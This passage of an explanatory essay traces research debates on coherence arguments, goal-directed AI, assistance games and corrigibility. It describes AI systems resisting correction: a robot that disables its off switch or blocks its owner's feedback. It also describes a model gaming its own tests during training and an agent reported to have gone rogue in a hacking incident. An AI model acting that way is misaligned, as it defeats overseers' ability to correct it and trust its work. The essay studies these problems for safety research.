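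No single ranking of the three jobs explains everything she might do. She may move from the better Paris offer to Rome, or from Rome to the worse Paris offer, yet she never loses money in a single series of choices. Her rule does depend on what she has turned down, so Shah's construction can still assign her a utility function over histories. The two objections complement each other, since the claim about utility maximization is trivial if utility functions can be defined over histories, and Thornley denies that there is a proof for anything narrower.

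### Coherence as a pressure

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, thinks that people who focus on proof miss how coherence matters in practice. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she points out that an argument can show that some kinds of behavior are more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that explaining a creature's behavior as coherent doesn't show that the creature is coherent, because coherence depends on what it actually wants and believes.

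Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 for a worse membership than the one it first bought for $5. An observer could suppose that the program likes exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants a good membership at a low price, and weighs quality against price differently each time, it has a reason to fix the inconsistency. So do its makers, and competitors without the flaw may drive it out of business.

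Grace expects such corrections to make systems more goal-directed, partly because inconsistent agents waste effort undoing their own work. She also expects them to change an agent's aims as little as possible. For example, a creature that wavers between trading ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades, or to start twitching on the ground. But she does not know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

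Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which claim he was disputing, and the two soon found that they mostly agreed. Grace divided the argument into two steps: a superintelligent machine has goals at least weakly, and anything that weakly has goals has reason to pursue them more consistently. Shah found the second step sensible, though he did not know how strong the effect would be, and said that his post was about the first. He was not sure that a superintelligent expert system, which applies rules written by specialists, would care about anything, and he had similar doubts about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reflects this agreement, concluding that systems that are already slightly goal-directed face some pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goals.

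Some of the confusion came from the word "imply" in the original title of Shah's post, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. In ordinary speech, "imply" often means "make more likely", so someone in the discussion with Grace suggested "entail", which the title now uses.

Ngo had a different complaint about Grace's essay. He argued that if she defines coherence by an agent's internal preferences, she needs to explain what an internal preference is, and that her closest attempt falls back on how the agent tends to behave. He compared utility to health points in a video game, where characters die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

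Daniel Kokotajlo, another forum contributor, answered that a proof that doctors should assign health points when deciding whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that this could help with triage, but not with designing an artificial liver, which requires an understanding of cells and tissues. He thought that designing an AI was more like designing the liver. His objection weakens Grace's argument as a guide to how an AI will work inside. It is less effective against her prediction that builders and competitors will weed out systems that waste money, since they can see the waste without a theory of preferences.

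### Training that rewards outcomes

The dispute resumed under Shah's post in 2026, when a commenter who had written about coherence before argued that Shah had missed how the original argument works. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for good results, and the commenter argued that almost any such training would penalize strategies that run in circles. It would therefore eliminate an AI with an overwhelming preference for some peculiar history, just as evolution eliminates animals that waste their energy. As evidence that trained AIs do pursue outcomes, the commenter cited the July 2026 hacking incident involving an OpenAI agent and the company Hugging Face. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) covers the incident.

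Someone replied that the argument has two parts. First, something has to make an AI care about outcomes. Second, a highly capable AI that cares about outcomes will tend to seek power and protect itself. Shah's point is that the second part is not enough, and the commenter's account of training is a good way to supply the first. The person who replied also said there should be a very strong default expectation that powerful AIs will care almost exclusively about outcomes. That expectation is not a theorem, so someone might still find a way of training AIs that turns out differently.

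Others argued about whether the post's title was false. One defender said that if an agent satisfies its own preferences perfectly, nobody can call it incoherent. Redefining coherence as skill at bringing about future outcomes would make the title false, but it would also make the argument circular.

The reply is right about the logic, and the commenter's premise is strong for systems trained mainly on results. How far the premise extends depends on what training rewards. A system that learns to finish a task well has learned to pursue outcomes within that task, but we need a further argument to show that it will pursue outcomes in the distant future.

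### What people are likely to build

Shah's own reason to expect goal-directed AI was an argument from economic efficiency, which relies on facts about people and markets rather than on mathematics. People have goals and want machines that help achieve them, and the most direct way to get such a machine is to build one that pursues a goal and give it the right goal. The machine could find methods its owner would never have thought of, and it would not have to wait for instructions. A company that insisted on human supervision at every step might lose business to one that didn't.

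In a review, Kosoy attributed to Shah the view that the best way to solve alignment is to build AI that is not goal-directed. Shah replied that he certainly didn't believe this any more, and doubted that he had when he wrote the sequence. He now thought that, since people want help with their goals, a person and an AI working together should form a goal-directed system. One way to achieve that is to build a goal-directed AI, which is well described as maximizing expected utility with a fairly simple utility function. But the AI might not need goals of its own. For example, a genie that does what people mean, and not just what they say, doesn't seem particularly goal-directed until someone gives it an instruction.

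Shah was not convinced that competition would force people to give up this arrangement. They could choose how much to supervise, from issuing a new instruction every minute to telling the AI once to pursue their considered values forever. Researchers could also make human feedback more efficient, and laws could reduce the pressure to compete. Still, he didn't know how to build an AI without goals, and most of the field was working on AIs that have them. He concluded that researchers should look for alternatives to goal-directed systems while working on aligning them.

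When Shah wrote the sequence, he thought that simply continuing with deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks through rewards, would not lead to AI with general human abilities. He later gave the approach a better chance of doing so. He also thought it likely, though not beyond reasonable doubt, that the approach would produce strongly goal-directed systems, so he now considered it more likely that powerful AI would have goals.

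Kosoy still thought that people would need goal-directed AI, because defending the world against a badly designed one would take long and sophisticated plans. Shah answered that planning does not require goals in his sense. Google Maps plans routes without trying to acquire resources or prevent anyone from switching it off. Kosoy replied that Google Maps only searches a map that people gave it. A generally intelligent planner would have to build its own model of the world, and any good enough model would show that power and survival are useful.

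Kosoy also thought that having people carry out the plans themselves would add little safety. If they follow a plan they can't understand, the AI is in effect acting through them, and if they can understand it, they might as well let the AI carry it out. Shah thought an AI that acts on its own plans was plausible but not necessary. Google Maps is too narrow a program to settle whether a superintelligent system must pursue goals. Kosoy's reply doesn't settle it either, because an AI can know that power would be useful for almost any goal without trying to get it, just as a historian can explain how to seize a throne without wanting one.

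## Narrow learning, continual feedback and corrigibility

If nothing forces a powerful AI to pursue one fixed goal, its builders don't have to get that goal exactly right before they switch it on, because they can keep correcting the system while it runs. Shah argues for this with the example of a car that has to drive itself from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors.

With perfect knowledge of the weather, the traffic and the friction of the road, someone could plan every turn of the wheel in advance, but in practice small errors add up. A car that stays one degree off course for 350 miles misses its destination by about six miles. A car with sensors needs much less foresight, because it only has to detect drift and steer back. Using control theory, the mathematics of such systems, engineers can prove that for many motion tasks a controller with feedback will reach its goal even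 if an adversary pushes against it, as long as the pushes are limited in strength. Without feedback, there is usually some push that ruins any given plan.

Ambitious value learning resembles the car without sensors because it must define good outcomes in advance for situations nobody has yet imagined. New technologies, and the changes they bring in what people want, correspond to the wind. Shah concludes that an AI that has learned only people's present subgoals needs continuing information about what they want if it acts on its own for a very long time, such as centuries. This information need not come as a correction every few seconds, but any proposal should explain where it will come from when circumstances have changed radically. For example, a plan that consults simulated, idealized people should give them experiences like those real people are having.

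Giving feedback is also easier than writing down a goal. Shah later explained on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, that a handwritten reward function is supposed to specify the best behavior in every possible circumstance, but no programmer has checked that it does. People can more easily give feedback on particular cases, by demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts or pointing out a bad move. He and his colleagues created a competition based on this idea in the video game Minecraft. Entrants had to train an agent, without being given a reward function, to do things such as make a waterfall and photograph it. The winning team relied on hand engineering and more than 80,000 labeled images, and a team with a more general learning method came close behind.

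The car analogy is imperfect because the driver knows where Los Angeles is, whereas people do not know exactly what they want in the long run. Their feedback can therefore be wrong, and an AI could influence it. Shah accepts that someone would also have to look after the process by which people work out their values.

Shah is less worried that the questions will become too hard for people to answer. By then, he argues, the AI will probably have learned the simple parts of what people want, including that they want to survive, and better AI tools will help people with the rest. This assumes that the dangerous questions are the easy ones, but a plan could be dangerous because its harmful step is hard to recognize.

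Shah's wider optimism about AI also rests partly on correction. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, he very roughly guessed a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those already worried about the long-term future. He gave most weight to his expectation that AI would develop gradually enough for researchers to fix problems as they appeared.

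### Why a learner might disable its own learning

Shah points out that the obvious way to build in feedback gives the AI an incentive to prevent that feedback. In this design, the AI keeps an estimate of the reward function, updates it whenever people give feedback, and always chooses the action that scores best on the current estimate. Suppose a household robot currently estimates that its owner wants a clear desk, but expects her to say tomorrow that she wants her papers left alone. By its current estimate, her correction will lead to years of messy desks, so the plan that scores best is to clear the desk and prevent the correction.

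A commenter suggested several fixes. The designers could make the robot treat feedback as something no physical action can affect, or penalize tampering by more than the robot could gain from it. They could also make the reward larger when the learning system is more certain, so that the robot has a reason to keep it running. Shah thought the penalty was promising and had not considered it before.

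His own next step was to have the AI take into account that its estimate will change. In an assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and an AI share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The AI assigns a probability to each possible reward function and learns from what the person does. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI whose instructions are written on an envelope. It starts making paperclips, stops if someone tells it that those aren't the instructions, and makes staples if told that the instructions are to make staples. This AI has no reason to disable its learning, because learning is how it finds out what counts as success.

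*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* tests this idea with the Off-Switch Game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Acting has an unknown value *U*, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always chooses correctly, deferring is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This is at least as much as the robot would get on average from acting or switching itself off, so it loses nothing by deferring.

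Suppose the robot is about to throw out some boxes in a garage. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that she wants to keep them, in which case it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting her decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will stop the robot if she wants to keep the boxes.

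If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is still better than acting as long as she errs less than 40 percent of the time. But if the robot becomes 95 percent sure that she wants the boxes gone, acting is worth 9, and deferring to her is worth only 8.5 if she errs one time in ten. The robot will then act without asking, because it deferred only while it was unsure enough about what she wanted, and learning reduces that uncertainty.

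Shah says that an AI with a correct model, enough initial weight on the true reward and sound reasoning might disable its off switch because it knows better than people what they want, and the result would be good for them. But people want an off switch because the model may be wrong. Suppose the robot has considered only two possibilities, that the owner wants the boxes taken to the dump or that she wants them taken to a charity shop. Moving them is good in both cases, so when she reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

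Uncertainty about the reward therefore protects people only against errors that the designers' model allows for. This protection depends heavily on the mistake model, as does inferring values from behavior. A safer design would obey a shutdown command even if most of its reasoning were faulty, for instance by relying on one small module that engineers could verify. Such a design is hard to get from value learning alone.

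Assistance games define what it would mean for a person and a machine to act rationally together when the person's preferences are fixed and known to her. Real people's preferences are neither, and Shah never presented the games as a blueprint. In a later exchange about cautious ways of handling uncertainty, he added that knowing how an AI ought to reason was not his main concern, because researchers would still not know how to get a neural network to reason that way.

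### From toy kitchens to Minecraft

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and nine co-authors worked out what assistance adds. Most systems that learn from feedback first learn a reward function and then, in a separate stage, act on it. An assistant in their sense does both at once, so it can choose actions partly for what it will learn from them and plan around answers it expects to get later. In one of their examples, a robot is baking a pie for someone who is away. Every pie she might want needs a crust, so the robot makes the crust first and asks about the filling when she returns. A system that had to finish learning before it acted would wait for her or guess.

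These were tiny simulated worlds, and for years nobody could solve assistance games in much larger ones. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including two of Shah's 2020 co-authors, reported a method that could. In their Minecraft game, a person builds a house and the assistant has to help without being told which of more than 10^400 possible designs the person wants. The method adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games, by adding a network that predicts the person's next actions and the likely rewards, and it uses those predictions to search ahead.

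The assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. When real people built houses with it, they needed significantly fewer actions. The experiments show that assistance games can produce useful helpers at a scale that once seemed infeasible. They do not test whether an assistant with a wrong model of its user would accept being switched off, and the house-building task gives it little reason to resist.

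### Other designs

*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) includes among its alternatives systems that do not pursue any single long-term goal. One is a corrigible agent in Christiano's sense, which *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* describes as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. Such an agent would leave its off switch alone because its user wants it to, even if it did not know what the user ultimately valued.

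Another possibility is an AI that learns and follows human norms. People who hire a cleaner don't write "do not break the vases" into the contract, because they can rely on an unwritten rule. Shah thinks norms are easier to infer than values, since most people manage to infer them, and that knowing what not to do may be enough for an AI to avoid catastrophe. People would stay in charge and could take their time working out their deeper values. But norms change, and powerful AI might change the world faster than norms can adapt. One commenter imagined an AI that followed the norm of saying interesting things with such superhuman skill that people could not stop reading its text. Another worried about a robot that would not enter a burning apartment because it had not been invited in.

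In *Alignment is social* (2025), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield takes a similar position. She argues that developers should align AI with the shared and changing norms of human societies instead of extracting preferences from individuals, and she considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient for this. Her earlier work on incomplete contracts was one of Shah's sources for the idea.

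Comprehensive AI Services, a proposal by Eric Drexler, replaces one general agent with many specialized systems. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a planner that spends an hour producing a plan, and a separate system that spends an hour carrying out the next step and leaves instructions for whatever comes after. Each may pursue a goal, but only for that hour. Critics expect that a single system trained end to end will eventually outperform such a collection. Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* notes that the proposal does not guarantee safety, because services that are harmless separately may create new risks together.

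Narrow learners could be parts of such larger systems. A recommender could learn which posts people think would improve a user's well-being, without learning what a good life is. Shah told TalkRL that the obstacle might be cost, since he estimated that scoring a post with GPT-3 would take perhaps ten million times as much computation as an ordinary recommender used. If the cost came down, he hoped regulators could require something like it, because they could then point to an alternative.

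Even for narrow tasks, inferring what someone wants can be better than copying them. A reader of *What is narrow value learning?* gave the example of a person who does one thing half the time and another thing the rest, when the AI can predict only the first in detail. An AI that copies this person will do something crazy half the time as it tries to reproduce behavior it doesn't understand, while an AI that infers the reward can stick to what it knows will work.

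Finally, developers can train the people who give the feedback. To interpret a reward function written by a person, an AI has to assume something about how the person came to write it. If the AI assumes that the function works well in the training environment but may fail elsewhere, the designer has to test the function thoroughly in that environment but doesn't have to foresee every other situation. Overseers could also learn to be cautious and keep options open, so that an AI trained on their judgments does the same.

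Each of these designs can be redescribed as maximizing something, such as "following a human's orders without doing anything that humans would reliably judge as crazy." Shah resists this redescription because it again raises the question of what happens if the goal is slightly wrong. He would like caution to be part of how the system reasons, so that there is no separate goal to get wrong, though he does not claim to know how to build this. Assistance games fall somewhere in between, because their AI pursues a goal but the goal comes from a person. Steven Byrnes, a commenter who also works on AI safety, compared an AI that studies its overseer to help her with one that studies a racecar to make it faster. He found them alike at a basic level, except that helping the overseer does not seem to require dangerous subgoals.

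### Wei Dai's objections

Dai asked whether Shah was more hopeful about these designs than about goal-directed AI. Dai himself was about equally pessimistic about both, and he thought goal-directed AI had advantages that would be hard for the alternatives to match.

One objection is about efficiency, which was also Shah's own reason for expecting goal-directed AI. Designers have to make an alternative both safe and efficient, and competition may push them back toward goal-directed systems. Shah replied that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is not efficient either, and he hoped to convince the people who might build one. He admitted that they might underestimate the danger or build it anyway in a race, and he considered the objection serious.

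Dai also pointed out that there was a body of theory about goal-directed agents but none about corrigibility, and he was not sure that a theory of corrigibility could exist. Shah would have liked one but did not think there was time, and he expected an informal solution to be good enough. Dai answered that theory also keeps informal thinking from going wrong, and that he found it confusing to think about corrigible agents at all. Shah strongly agreed and called this the biggest downside of trying to build agents without goals.

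Shah and Dai spent longest on human unreliability. A system that keeps people in charge inherits their weaknesses, including their openness to manipulation and their failures to cooperate. Shah objected that an AI's goal would also have to come from people. Dai suggested that it could come from idealized people. Shah said that real people could choose to defer to those idealized people, but Dai replied that they might be corrupted first. Shah conceded that an AI with the goal of deferring to idealized people could solve this problem, and that it was unclear whether an AI without goals could. This is the strongest objection to the feedback argument, because human feedback helps only while the people giving it have sound judgment.

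Dai's remaining worry is about narrow learning. People's present subgoals depend on their final goals and can lapse when circumstances change. For example, someone stops wanting a currency that no longer buys anything. Shah relies on feedback to catch such changes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy have since formalized a version of this worry in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Learned reward functions, they argue, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means, because people's beliefs about how to reach their goals affect their judgments. Even slight confusion of the two can produce behavior that serves the person's real goals poorly. An AI that had learned to value money for its own sake would keep collecting it after its owner had no more use for it. Frequent feedback would expose the error in ordinary use, but perhaps too late if the AI acted quickly.

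Shah saw narrow learning as a possible route to corrigibility, in which an AI that learned and served its overseers' present aims would also learn that they wanted to stay in control. He did not expect narrow learning alone to keep AI safe. He was slightly less optimistic about this route, which he called indirect, than about training a system to be corrigible from the start, for example by having it imitate an overseer who behaves corrigibly.

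### Later agendas

Posts that link to *What is ambitious value learning?* include one from 2020 that offers a simple motivation for corrigibility. Another, from 2024, argues that AI that follows instructions is easier to build and more likely than AI with the right values. A training program for new safety researchers also linked to it in 2024. These links show that people working on these questions knew the sequence, but they don't show that it changed their minds.

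The most direct connection is Shah himself, who moved to DeepMind after his doctorate and co-authored *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", with Sebastian Farquhar and others. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to reward at any later point, so an AI can find a long plan that scores well for reasons its overseers would reject. MONA strengthens each action only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgment of whether the action looks like a good step. The AI can still act with the future in mind, but only as far as the overseer can see why the step makes sense.

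In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, the reward for passing also reinforced the choice of tests, and the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass whether or not the code was correct. Under MONA, a judge scored the tests when the model wrote them, and the test-writing step received no reward if the code later passed. The model therefore no longer gained by making the tests easy, and nobody had to detect the cheating. The drawback is that the AI will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to recognize, which is a version of Dai's point about efficiency. The method resembles the one-hour planner, another idea Shah has worked on, but the resemblance is not evidence that one led to the other.

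Shah also led *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans at length. It defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent, and proposes two lines of defense. Developers try to train a model that does what they intend, using AI assistance to help people judge work they could not evaluate alone. They also monitor the model and restrict its access as though the training had failed. Neither defense requires a complete utility function for humanity. The AI assistance resembles Shah's answer to the worry about questions that are too hard. The monitoring and access restrictions go beyond the sequence, where he mostly asked how to make the AI itself want correction. By then he considered goal-directed AI more likely than he had in 2019, which makes a defense that does not depend on the AI's aims more valuable.

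Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, combines good values with support for human oversight. It describes the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have, including honesty and care for others, but for now it generally gives higher priority to not undermining people's ability to correct AI. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to resist correction. Anthropic wants both good values and support for oversight because training might fail to instill either one. If Claude's values turn out to be bad, oversight gives people a chance to fix them, and if its support for oversight fails, good values may still limit the harm.

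In the Off-Switch Game, the robot stops deferring once it is sure enough of what its owner wants. Under the constitution, Claude is supposed to accept correction even when it is sure that it is right, so its deference should survive learning, provided that training has actually produced this disposition. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that safety will depend less on AIs sharing people's long-term aims than on their refusing particular kinds of action, such as going rogue. Such an AI is close to the kind of system Shah hoped for in 2019, in which caution is part of how the AI chooses what to do. Neither document establishes that his essay was the source of these ideas.
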